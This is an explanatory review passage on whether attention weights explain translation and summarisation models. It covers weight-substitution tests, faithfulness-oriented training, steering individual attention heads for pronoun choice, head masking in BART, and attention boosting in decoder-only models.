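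Function words make up 68% of the output and content words 32%. At least one of the three alternatives therefore gave the same word for about 53% of all tokens ($0.68 \times 0.68 + 0.32 \times 0.21$).

Punctuation accounts for only a little of this. Commas, full stops and end-of-sentence tokens are about 23% of the function words, and without them the survival rate for function words would still be about 64%.

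The three substitutions also test slightly different things. With uniform weights, *verfügbar* would still get a tenth of the attention in a ten-token sentence, so an unchanged output word shows only that producing it didn't require concentrated attention on *verfügbar*. Removing the top weight is a stricter test, because the decoder gets nothing directly from the position it had attended to most. By the same arithmetic, about 40% of all tokens stayed the same under that substitution.

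### How a word can stay the same

One possible reason is that the target prefix already determines the word. The token *'t*, as in *don't*, survived at least one of the three substitutions in 96% of cases, and *be* in 91%. Many of the content words that survived most often belong to common phrases: *bit* (88%), *course* (87%), *thank* (83%) and *states* (73%), which presumably often followed *united*. The word *just*, which English grammar rarely requires, survived in only 29% of cases. The 20 content words that survived most often account for about a third of all surviving content words, so the average of 21% combines very different rates for common and rare words.

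The decoder's state is another source of information. In this model,

$$s_t = f(y_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, c_{t-1}), \qquad P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(s_t, c_t)\big).$$

The state $s_t$ includes the previous step's context vector, which the model computed with its original attention. For example, if the decoder attended to *verfügbar* while writing *material*, it could have kept some information about *verfügbar* that altering $\alpha_t$ doesn't remove.

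The encoder also spreads information over neighbouring positions. *Alle* comes just before *verfügbar*, and half of the encoder reads the sentence from right to left, so it has just processed *verfügbar* when it computes its vector for *alle*. The decoder may therefore have got *accessible* from the vector for *alle*. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) gives another example, in which a model translates the Czech phrase *za posledních sto let* ("for the last hundred years") as *for the last century*. The model attends to *sto* ("hundred") when it writes *century*, but it still writes *century* when there is no attention on *sto*. The vector for the next word, *let* ("years"), could easily contain enough information to produce *century*.

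The test can't tell these routes apart, and more than one may contribute to the same word. The sensitivity checks give some clues.

When Moradi and colleagues set all the weights to 0, the decoder received a context vector of zeros, and the only words that stayed the same were commas. They suggest that the decoder is very good at predicting commas from the prefix. But such a decoder should also be able to predict the *'t* in *don't*, and every *'t* changed. A simpler explanation is that the model may have written a comma at every step whenever its context vector was all zeros. This would fit the results, because commas make up 9% of the function words and 9% of the function words stayed the same, so nearly every comma must have stayed the same. Moradi and colleagues don't report what the other words changed to, which would show whether this explanation is right.

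The zero-weight result therefore shows only that this decoder, which always received a context vector in training, can't work normally without one. The prefix may still contain enough information to determine function words.

When all the weight was on the original top position, 83% of content words and 71% of function words stayed the same. Spreading the remaining weight evenly over the other positions raised the figure for function words by 15 points, to 86%, but the figure for content words by only 3 points. Function words seem to benefit from general information about the sentence, and it matters little how the model distributes the smaller weights. For most content words, the top position supplies enough information, and none of the three alternatives gives the same word. This is fairly good evidence that the highest weight marks something the model needs when it chooses a content word.

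### Translations that stop too early

In 94% of 6,748 cases, the model still wrote the end-of-sentence token, which finishes a translation, with at least one of the substituted sets of attention weights. Moradi and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding by Shi, Knight and Yuret that some units in a translator's hidden state track the length of the output. They conclude that the model stops when it receives a signal from such units, and that developers shouldn't use attention weights to find out why a translation ended early.

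The high survival rate supports part of this. We can learn little from a heatmap of the final step about why the model stopped there, because it would usually have stopped with different weights too. But no end-of-sentence token survived when all the weights were 0, so length-tracking units alone can't have been enough, at least with such an unusual context vector. When all the weight was on the last encoder vector, 99% survived. The model may often attend to that vector anyway when it finishes a sentence, in which case this replacement hardly changed the weights.

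The 94% figure covers all end-of-sentence tokens, most of which were presumably in the right place. Tokens that came too early might behave differently, but Moradi and colleagues don't report them separately. The test also doesn't rule out that attention at earlier steps caused the model to stop. Suppose a model never attends to the last clause of a sentence and then stops. Changing the weights at the final step might make no difference, but the earlier rows of the heatmap would still show that the model had skipped the clause.

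Other research on missing text includes *Attention Focusing for Neural Machine Translation by Bridging Source and Target Embeddings* (2017), which Moradi and colleagues cite on early stopping. It describes a model that translates the end-of-sentence token better. The model's translations also shared more words with the reference translations, a rough sign that it left less out.

*Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective* (2024) reports that models give the end-of-sentence token a lower probability when a translation is incomplete, but that this penalty can be too small to prevent omissions. Each word a model adds lowers the total probability of its translation. If the model leaves out three words that would each have had a probability of 0.2, it avoids multiplying the total by 0.008. The complete translation then has the higher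 probability only if the end-of-sentence token is more than 125 times less likely after the incomplete translation than after the complete one. The penalty therefore has to grow with the number of missing words.

Some causes of early stopping lie in how the models are trained. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) found that the most probable translation was empty for about half of the sentences given to German-English models. The paper attributes this to label smoothing, a training method that makes a model less certain of the correct words, and to the use of the same end-of-sentence token for translations of every length. When the researchers used different end tokens for different lengths, empty translations were no longer the most probable. A heatmap wouldn't have revealed either cause. A better place to start investigating an early stop is the probability of the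 end-of-sentence token and of the words that could have replaced it.

### What the test can establish

If a word stays the same when the weights are replaced, the model didn't need the original attention pattern to produce it at that step, but may still have used it. For example, in the normal run the model may have taken *accessible* from the vector for *verfügbar*, even though the vector for *alle* or the prefix would have been enough.

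Moradi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They accept the uniqueness premise from the dispute over text classifiers, so they count the 53% of tokens with an alternative as evidence against attention as an explanation. A reader who rejects that premise for classifiers can also reject it for translation. But the result is still a problem for anyone who takes a heatmap as evidence that the model would have written something else if it had attended elsewhere, because about half of the tokens stay the same under at least one of the three alternatives.

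A changed word is harder to interpret because the decoder may have lost information it needed or received a context vector unlike any in training. Random permutation changed more words than uniform weights did, and Moradi and colleagues think this is because shuffling often puts a high weight on an arbitrary word, which adds misleading information. If so, some words changed because of the misleading information, even if the decoder didn't need the original weights to produce them. We therefore can't conclude that the original attention was necessary for all of the 79% of content words that changed under all three substitutions.

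The test also records only which word has the highest probability. As Serrano and Smith warned about translation, a change in that word may be as trivial as *available* replacing *accessible*. A word's probability could also fall from 0.95 to 0.30, and the test would count no change if the word was still the most probable.

The 53% is a lower bound on how often an alternative exists, since three substitutions are a tiny sample of all possible weights. A search like the one Jain and Wallace ran on classifiers would probably find alternatives for more words, though some of those alternatives might be very unnatural.

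All these results come from a recurrent model that translates into English, and Moradi and colleagues left other target languages for later work. In a language where articles and endings vary more, function words might stay the same less often when the weights are replaced, because the words already generated would leave more options for the next one. Moradi and colleagues also left out Transformers, because these have many attention heads and the output may depend on some more than others. In a less precise test, Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of a Transformer translator. Shuffling cross-attention was among the most damaging changes, because it nearly cut the decoder off from the source.

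### Training a model to depend on its attention

In 2021, Moradi and colleagues turned the test into a measure of faithfulness and then trained models to do better on it. The measure is

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{number of output tokens that change under every substitution}}{\text{number of output tokens}} .$$

They follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and evaluating it without human judgement. They also now shuffle the weights several times, stopping as soon as the output word changes. A word can therefore count as changed even if most shuffles would have left it the same, which raises the measured faithfulness of attention.

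$F(M)$ is a count, so it has no useful gradient for training. Moradi and colleagues replaced it with the log-probability of the original word under altered attention and added this to the usual translation loss:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \log P(\hat y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \alpha'^{(k)}_t),$$

where $k$ runs over the three substitutions. Training minimises $L$, so the model does better if $\hat y_t$ becomes unlikely whenever its attention is wrong. Lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, for example, lowers the logarithm from −0.69 to −2.30. They cut the reward off at −2.5, a probability of about 0.08, because the term could otherwise grow without limit and swamp the translation loss. The weights $\lambda_k$ were 0.5 for removing the top weight, 0.375 for uniform weights and 0.125 for shuffling. Training with this loss from the start went badly, so they trained each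 model normally and then continued with the new loss.

The models were again recurrent, for German-English and for Czech-English with 101,225 training pairs. For comparison, Moradi and colleagues also trained models to concentrate their attention on fewer words, which people often assume makes attention easier to trust. The table gives the percentage of words that changed under every substitution.

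| Training | Czech-English, content words | Czech-English, function words | German-English, content words | German-English, function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78 | 33 | 76 | 32 |
| New loss | 89 | 82 | 89 | 86 |
| More concentrated attention | 73 | 33 | 76 | 33 |

Assuming the mix of function and content words stayed the same, the share of words that the German-English model changed rose from about 46% to about 87%. Every part of speech changed more often in both language pairs. The rate for numbers rose least in German-English, from 84% to 86%, as expected, since the prefix can't supply them.

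Concentrating the attention halved the average entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they are spread, but it didn't help. The models trained with the new loss had slightly more spread-out attention than the ordinary ones. So a heatmap with one bright cell per row is no more likely than a more diffuse one to show what the output depends on, at least by this test.

Translation quality rose slightly, from 19.68 to 20.4 BLEU for Czech-English and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German-English, averaged over three models each. The ordinary models also received extra training, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the new loss stops the decoder from relying too much on the prefix, and some of their examples fit this. The ordinary model translated *es ist alles hier* ("it's all here") as *it's all right*, while the retrained model wrote *it's all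 here*. For a phrase ending in *im norden* ("in the north"), the ordinary model wrote *from north america* and the retrained model wrote *from north*. Both of the ordinary model's errors look like common English phrases that the decoder completed without using the source. However, these are selected examples, and *from north* is still not a good translation.

### Does the training reveal the model's reasoning?

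The new loss changes how the model works, so it can't reveal how the original model produced its words. Moradi and colleagues say that it "seems to tighten the dependence of the decoder on the attention component". The retrained model's heatmaps can't explain a mistake in the original's translation, because the retrained model may arrive at the same word in a different way or not make the mistake at all. A developer who can use the retrained model instead of the original gets heatmaps that are harder to contradict.

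A high $F(M)$ is ambiguous even for the retrained model. The decoder may now rely more on the source words it attends to, or it may have learned to recognise abnormal attention and write something else in response. The second behaviour would lower the loss without making the normal heatmap any more informative. The German-English results suggest that the decoder learned to do this to some extent. With uniform weights, 48% of function words changed before retraining and 100%, to the nearest per cent, changed after it. These must include almost every *'t* after *don*, although hardly any other token can follow *don* in English. The model didn't need the source to predict those tokens, so the changes are better evidence of what the training did than of where the information came from.

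Moradi and colleagues also trained models on one substitution and tested them on the others, to see whether the models had only learned to recognise one kind of abnormal attention. Training the Czech-English model only on shuffled weights raised the share of function words that changed from 48% to 97% with uniform weights, and from 46% to 74% when they removed the top weight. Training only on uniform weights raised the share from 46% to just 56% when they removed the top weight. So the training carries over to other substitutions, but how far depends on which one the model trained on.

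The improvement in BLEU is better evidence that something changed in normal use, since the altered weights aren't used when the model translates the test sentences. But the improvement is small, and almost any kind of regularisation can produce a small improvement. A more direct test would be to delete the attended word from the source and check whether this affects the retrained model more than the ordinary one. Moradi and colleagues also record only whether a word changes, not what it changes to. If attention on *alle* made the model write *everyone* instead of *accessible*, that would be much stronger evidence that the output follows the attention.

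## Steering single attention heads

Replacing all the attention weights at one decoding step is a good test for a recurrent translator, which has a single set of weights. A Transformer has dozens or hundreds of heads. To test whether it matters that one head attends from one particular word to another, researchers have to change that head's attention and leave the other heads alone. It also helps to use a task where people know which word the choice depends on, such as translating pronouns.

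### Choosing between *er*, *sie* and *es*

A German pronoun must match the grammatical gender of the noun it refers to, so the right translation of *it* depends on which German noun the translation used earlier. For the English sentences *I bought a car. It is red.*, if the first became *Ich habe einen Wagen gekauft*, the second has to start with *Er*, because *Wagen* is masculine. If the translation used *Auto*, which is neuter, the second has to start with *Es*. A feminine noun such as *Lampe* ("lamp") would need *Sie*.

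Such errors barely affect BLEU scores, since one wrong pronoun changes only one word in a sentence. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced a separate test, ContraPro. It has 12,000 English sentences containing *it*, with 4,000 for each of three German pronouns. According to the review *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), models that read earlier sentences scored up to 20 percentage points higher on this test than models that didn't, while their BLEU scores barely improved.

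The scoring is contrastive, meaning that the model scores given translations instead of writing its own. It receives the English text, the human translation of the earlier sentences, and several versions of the current German sentence that differ only in the pronoun (*Er ist rot*, *Sie ist rot*, *Es ist rot*). The probability of each version is the product of its token probabilities, and the model is correct if the right version has the highest probability. Any tokens before the pronoun are the same in every version, so the result depends on the pronoun and what follows it. With three versions, guessing would be right a third of the time.

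Contrastive scoring isolates the choice of pronoun, but it doesn't measure how far the correct pronoun outscores the others. It also can't show what the model would have written by itself, which might have included none of the three pronouns.

### Setting the attention to a chosen value

*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to two encoder-decoder Transformers. One is OpusMT, a small English-German model with 144 heads. The other is a version of the multilingual model NLLB-200 with about 600 million parameters and 576 heads. Both had learned to translate single sentences, so the researchers trained them further on talks, with one or more earlier sentences placed before the current one.

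Their method sets the total attention that a head gives to a cue, such as the noun behind a pronoun, to a chosen value $C$. It does this by changing the cue's score before the softmax. If the cue has $m$ tokens and $H_k$ is the score of any other token $k$, the new score for each cue token is

$$\tilde H = \log\left(\frac{C}{m\,(1-C)}\sum_{k \notin \text{cue}} \exp(H_k)\right).$$

Suppose the cue is a single token and the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens add up to 10. To give the cue half the attention, its exponentiated score must also be 10, so its score must be $\log 10$, or about 2.3. To give it 99% of the attention ($C = 0.99$), its exponentiated score must be 990, since $990/(990+10) = 0.99$, so its score must be $\log 990$, or about 6.9.

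The other tokens share the remaining weight in their original proportions. If one of them had 60% of their combined weight, it gets a weight of 0.3 when $C$ is 0.5, but only 0.006 when $C$ is 0.99. Mąka and colleagues disregard cases where accuracy fell at $C = 0.99$, because steering the head towards one word may have left too little weight on another word it needed. They also disregard cases where accuracy rose at $C = 0.01$.

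They steered attention along several routes by which information about the noun could reach the pronoun:

- In the encoder, from *it* to the English noun.
- In cross-attention, from the step that predicts the German pronoun to the English noun, or to *it*.
- In decoder self-attention, from the same step to the German noun.

The last route can end at either of two positions, because the decoder predicts *Wagen* at one position and receives it as input at the next. The same distinction between output step and input step affects word alignments.

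### Attending, needed and helpful

The experiment measures each of the three properties that a head's "function" can refer to. A head *attends* to the cue if its average weight there is high. Its attention is *needed* if accuracy falls when the researchers lower it to 0.01. More attention would be *helpful* if accuracy rises when they raise it to 0.99. Each of these heads has a different combination:

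| Head and the word it may attend to | Attends | Needed | Helpful if raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpusMT, decoder layer 6, head 4: German noun | yes | yes | yes |
| NLLB-200, decoder layer 9, head 9: German noun, as input | yes | yes | no |
| NLLB-200, encoder layer 12, head 4: English noun | yes | no | no |
| OpusMT, encoder layer 2, head 8: English noun | no | no | yes |

A heatmap shows only the first property. Raising the fourth head's attention improved accuracy by up to 2 points, although in a heatmap that head looks irrelevant and the first three look alike.

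In OpusMT, the first head in the table had the largest effect. Lowering its attention to the German noun reduced accuracy by more than 10 points, and raising it increased accuracy by more than 5. Only one encoder head gave much attention to the English noun, and its attention was needed in every version of the model. In cross-attention, at least six heads attended from the German pronoun to *it*, but only two of them affected accuracy when steered. No cross-attention head gave much attention to the English noun, though one would have improved accuracy if it had.

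NLLB-200 gave similar results for German. The heads with the largest effects were again in the decoder's self-attention, where raising one head's attention to the noun gained almost 3 points. Several cross-attention heads attended to *it*, but steering them made little difference.

For French, Mąka and colleagues used a similar test with 14,000 examples and two versions of each translation. More encoder heads attended to the English noun than in the German test, and none of them responded to steering. But the model already chose correctly in almost 92% of the French examples, compared with 78% of the German ones, so there was less room for improvement. Some heads, including three in the decoder, behaved the same way for both languages.

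It makes sense that the decoder's own attention matters most here, because the choice between *er* and *es* depends on whether the German text already contains *Wagen* or *Auto*, and the English *car* could be translated as either. Mąka and colleagues also report that the most responsive heads are in the higher layers, perhaps because a head can attend to the right noun only after the model has mostly determined that the next word is a pronoun. The usual cross-attention heatmap doesn't show the decoder's attention to the German text, so it can't explain the choice of pronoun.

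This route is probably less useful in practice than the test suggests. The German context came from a human translator, so the noun in it was always right. A model that translates a whole document uses its own earlier output as context, and that output may contain the wrong noun or none.

They also checked whether a head's attention to the cue was higher in the examples that the model got right. The OpusMT head with the largest effect had the highest correlation, above 0.3, but steering other heads also made a large difference despite their low correlations. So even comparing attention with success on individual examples is only a rough substitute for changing the attention.

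### From steering to training

Steering requires someone to mark the right noun in every example, and the method then directs the head's attention to it. A gain at $C = 0.99$ therefore shows that the later layers can use the information if the head passes it on, but not that the head could find the noun without steering.

To test that, Mąka and colleagues froze all of OpusMT except the query and key projections of one head, which determine where it attends, and trained these to reproduce the steered scores on other texts. The trained model then had to find the right word without help. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the unsteered models, which scored 78.35% with one earlier sentence as context and 79.08% with three.

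| Head, and where its attention goes from the German pronoun | One sentence, steered | One sentence, trained | Three sentences, steered | Three sentences, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder layer 6, head 4: German noun | 5.18 | 3.73 | 7.20 | 2.96 |
| Decoder layer 6, head 6: German noun | 2.83 | 1.66 | 3.60 | 1.10 |
| Decoder layer 6, head 7: German noun, as input | 2.89 | 2.34 | 3.64 | 1.86 |
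| Cross-attention layer 5, head 1: *it* | 2.43 | 2.33 | 2.56 | 2.15 |

Training the cross-attention head recovered nearly all of the gain from steering. Its task is easy because the word *it* is in the sentence that the model is translating. The decoder heads have to pick one noun out of several. With three earlier sentences to search, training recovered less than half of the gain for the first two heads in the table and about half for the third. Mąka and colleagues suggest that this is either because few of their training examples had a noun two or more sentences back, or because the vectors that reach these heads may not contain enough information to identify the right noun. BLEU on ordinary test sentences barely changed, so the training didn't damage the rest of the translation.

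They also steered pairs of heads together to see whether their gains overlapped. If steering two heads separately gained 3 and 2 points, and steering them together gained 4.5, the overlap would be 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. The overlap was below 30% in all the models they tested, so most of the gain from one head was distinct from the gain from another.

### Fifty scenarios in decoder-only models

In September 2026, Maka and the same three colleagues extended the method to decoder-only language models, where information passes between tokens only through self-attention. They studied two sizes of EuroLLM (1.7 and 9 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) and Gemma 3 (1 billion).

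Steering every head separately becomes expensive at this size. The larger EuroLLM has 1,344 heads, and with ten possible routes for each, a full search would take 13,440 runs through the test set, or 5,824 hours of computing on a graphics processor. Maka and colleagues therefore used gradients to decide which heads to steer. For each example they computed the loss

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \max_i P(w_i) - P(c)\Big),$$

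where $c$ is the correct word and the $w_i$ are the wrong ones. If the correct pronoun has a probability of 0.3 and the best wrong one 0.5, the loss is 0.2. If the correct one is ahead, the loss is 0. The gradient of this loss with respect to an attention weight estimates how much a small increase in that weight would help. They averaged the gradients over the whole test set and usually steered only the top 3% of combinations of head and route, which cut the time to 175 hours.

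The gradients must be averaged over many examples because, for a single example, the gradient could change sign as the researchers moved the attention from 0.01 to 0.99, so it didn't reliably predict the effect of a large change. For the three heads they examined closely, the average over many examples changed steadily in one direction. The reported gains come from actually steering the selected heads, so they don't depend on the gradients being accurate.

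The 50 scenarios combine these four models with translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian, and with up to four problems that depend on context. Besides pronouns, these include choosing between a formal and an informal *you*, supplying the full verb where English has only a short form such as *I did*, and choosing the right form of a noun. No gain was statistically significant for formality or noun forms, possibly because the test data didn't mark the words that the choice depended on.

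A head's average attention was again a poor guide to the effect of steering it. In the smaller EuroLLM, head 9 of layer 14 attended strongly from the predicted pronoun to *it*, but increasing this attention did not improve accuracy. When the researchers set the attention to values from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy stayed within the range expected from chance in all four languages. This suggests that the head was not already contributing as much as it could, because in that case accuracy should have fallen at lower attention and levelled off above the usual value.

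Maka and colleagues also steered two other heads, in layer 18 of the same model, and results improved for different routes, languages and kinds of ambiguity. They call these heads "general-purpose". A head that helps when pointed at a noun may therefore not have the role of finding nouns. It may just be good at passing on whatever it attends to.

The size of the gain from steering a head doesn't predict how much of that gain a model can learn through training. The smaller EuroLLM, with one earlier sentence as context, chose the right German pronoun 83.14% of the time. Steering head 15 of layer 21 towards *it* added 3.58 points, the most of the four cases that were also trained, but training the head to attend to that word added only 1.00. Steering head 4 of layer 19 towards the German noun added 2.84 points, and training it to attend there added 2.72.

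### Do other heads do the same job?

Maka and colleagues suggest that heads such as the one in layer 14 have no effect because other heads attend to the same word, so the model still gets the information. They point to head 9 of layer 15, which also attends from the predicted pronoun to *it*.

An experimenter could test this by lowering the attention of both heads at once. If lowering either one alone reduces accuracy by, say, 0.2 points and lowering both reduces it by 5, each head was compensating for the other. If lowering both still barely reduces accuracy, a third head might be involved, and the experimenter could lower the attention of more heads until accuracy falls or no head attends to *it* any more. If accuracy never falls, the model didn't need this attention to choose pronouns, and redundancy among these heads is the wrong explanation.

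The earlier experiment with pairs of heads doesn't answer the question. It raised attention instead of lowering it, tested heads chosen for responding well to steering, and used encoder-decoder models. Even if the gains from helpful heads overlap little, heads that attend to the cue without any visible effect could still be highly redundant.

Another possible explanation is that the head passes on very little from *it* despite the high weight. Measuring the length of the weighted value vector would show whether this is the case. Or the head might contribute to some other choice that a pronoun test can't detect. Mąka and colleagues preferred this second explanation for heads of the same type in their 2024 paper.

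Pruning whole heads has the same problem. Steering changes only a single link between words, but we still can't tell from a null result what the model would do if the other links were gone too.

### Hiding parts of an article from a summariser

Summarisation involves more choices than a pronoun test with two or three possible answers, because the model has to select a few facts from a long article. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) used cross-attention to control that selection in BART without changing the model's parameters. They marked some words of the article as important and set the attention scores of all the others to minus infinity in chosen heads, so that those heads could attend only to the important words.

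To find out which heads mattered, they identified the important words in each article by matching it with its human summary. They then compared the ROUGE score when they used these words to mask a head with the score when the head's attention was uniform. The difference was largest in the top layer, and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail the best result came from masking 15 of that layer's 16 heads. The gain from masking all of a layer's heads together differed from the sum of their separate gains, so the heads didn't select content independently.

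Those numbers overstate the effect of pointing a head at the right words, because the masks revealed part of the human summary. Uniform attention may also make the summary worse than usual, which would widen the gap. A fairer test used a separate model to predict the important words and compared the masked BART with ordinary BART. ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the human summary, rose from 44.19 to 45.54 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 53.00 to 53.52 on New York Times articles. On a third dataset, whose summaries reuse less of the article's wording, masking barely helped.

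Cao and Wang provide the clearest evidence that masking changes the choice of content. They took a BART model trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and gave it New York Times articles. Masks from a selector trained on 10,000 New York Times examples raised its ROUGE-1 score from 31.11 to 34.98. BART itself had learned nothing new about what a New York Times summary should contain, so that information must have come from the masks.

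Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries. They found the masked version more informative in 36.0% of judgements and the ordinary version more informative in 19.3%, and the rest were ties. They saw less difference in whether the summaries reported the article correctly, with 82.7% of judgements tied and the others split almost evenly. Redirecting cross-attention apparently changed the summaries' content more than their accuracy, which is consistent with the finding that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misstate their meaning.

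This comes close to the test that Baan and colleagues proposed for the head that attended to locations. But Cao and Wang measured overlap and preferences across whole summaries and didn't check whether a particular fact appeared when its words became visible and disappeared when they were hidden. Such a test would also be imprecise, because the encoder mixes information from the surrounding context into each word's representation.

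### When more attention changes little

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya reported in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* that models' behaviour mostly did not follow their attention. They studied decoder-only models with up to 3.2 billion parameters: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2. Earlier work had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain its context, so they added a constant to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers, and tested whether the models made better use of earlier text.

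With the largest constant, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in the smaller LLaMA. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT did somewhat better over short distances and somewhat worse over longer ones, with a net effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds. The account of this experiment gives the changes in percentage points but doesn't define the score, so their size is hard to judge.

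In another experiment, inserting new commas between content words helped prediction in some of the models, compared with inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of the information their vectors accumulate, not because of how much attention they receive. But both explanations can be true, because other positions in a Transformer can use a comma's vector only by attending to it. The random words were also inserted at random positions, so part of the commas' advantage may come from their positions.

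The null results are good evidence that more attention to a useful kind of token does not automatically improve a model, but weaker evidence that attention has no effect. Dangal and Shakya verified the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. They also changed every head in the same way, so a gain from one head could cancel a loss from another. The change was also small. In the smaller LLaMA, the average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139, whereas steering a head to $C = 0.99$ gives nearly all of its attention to one chosen word.
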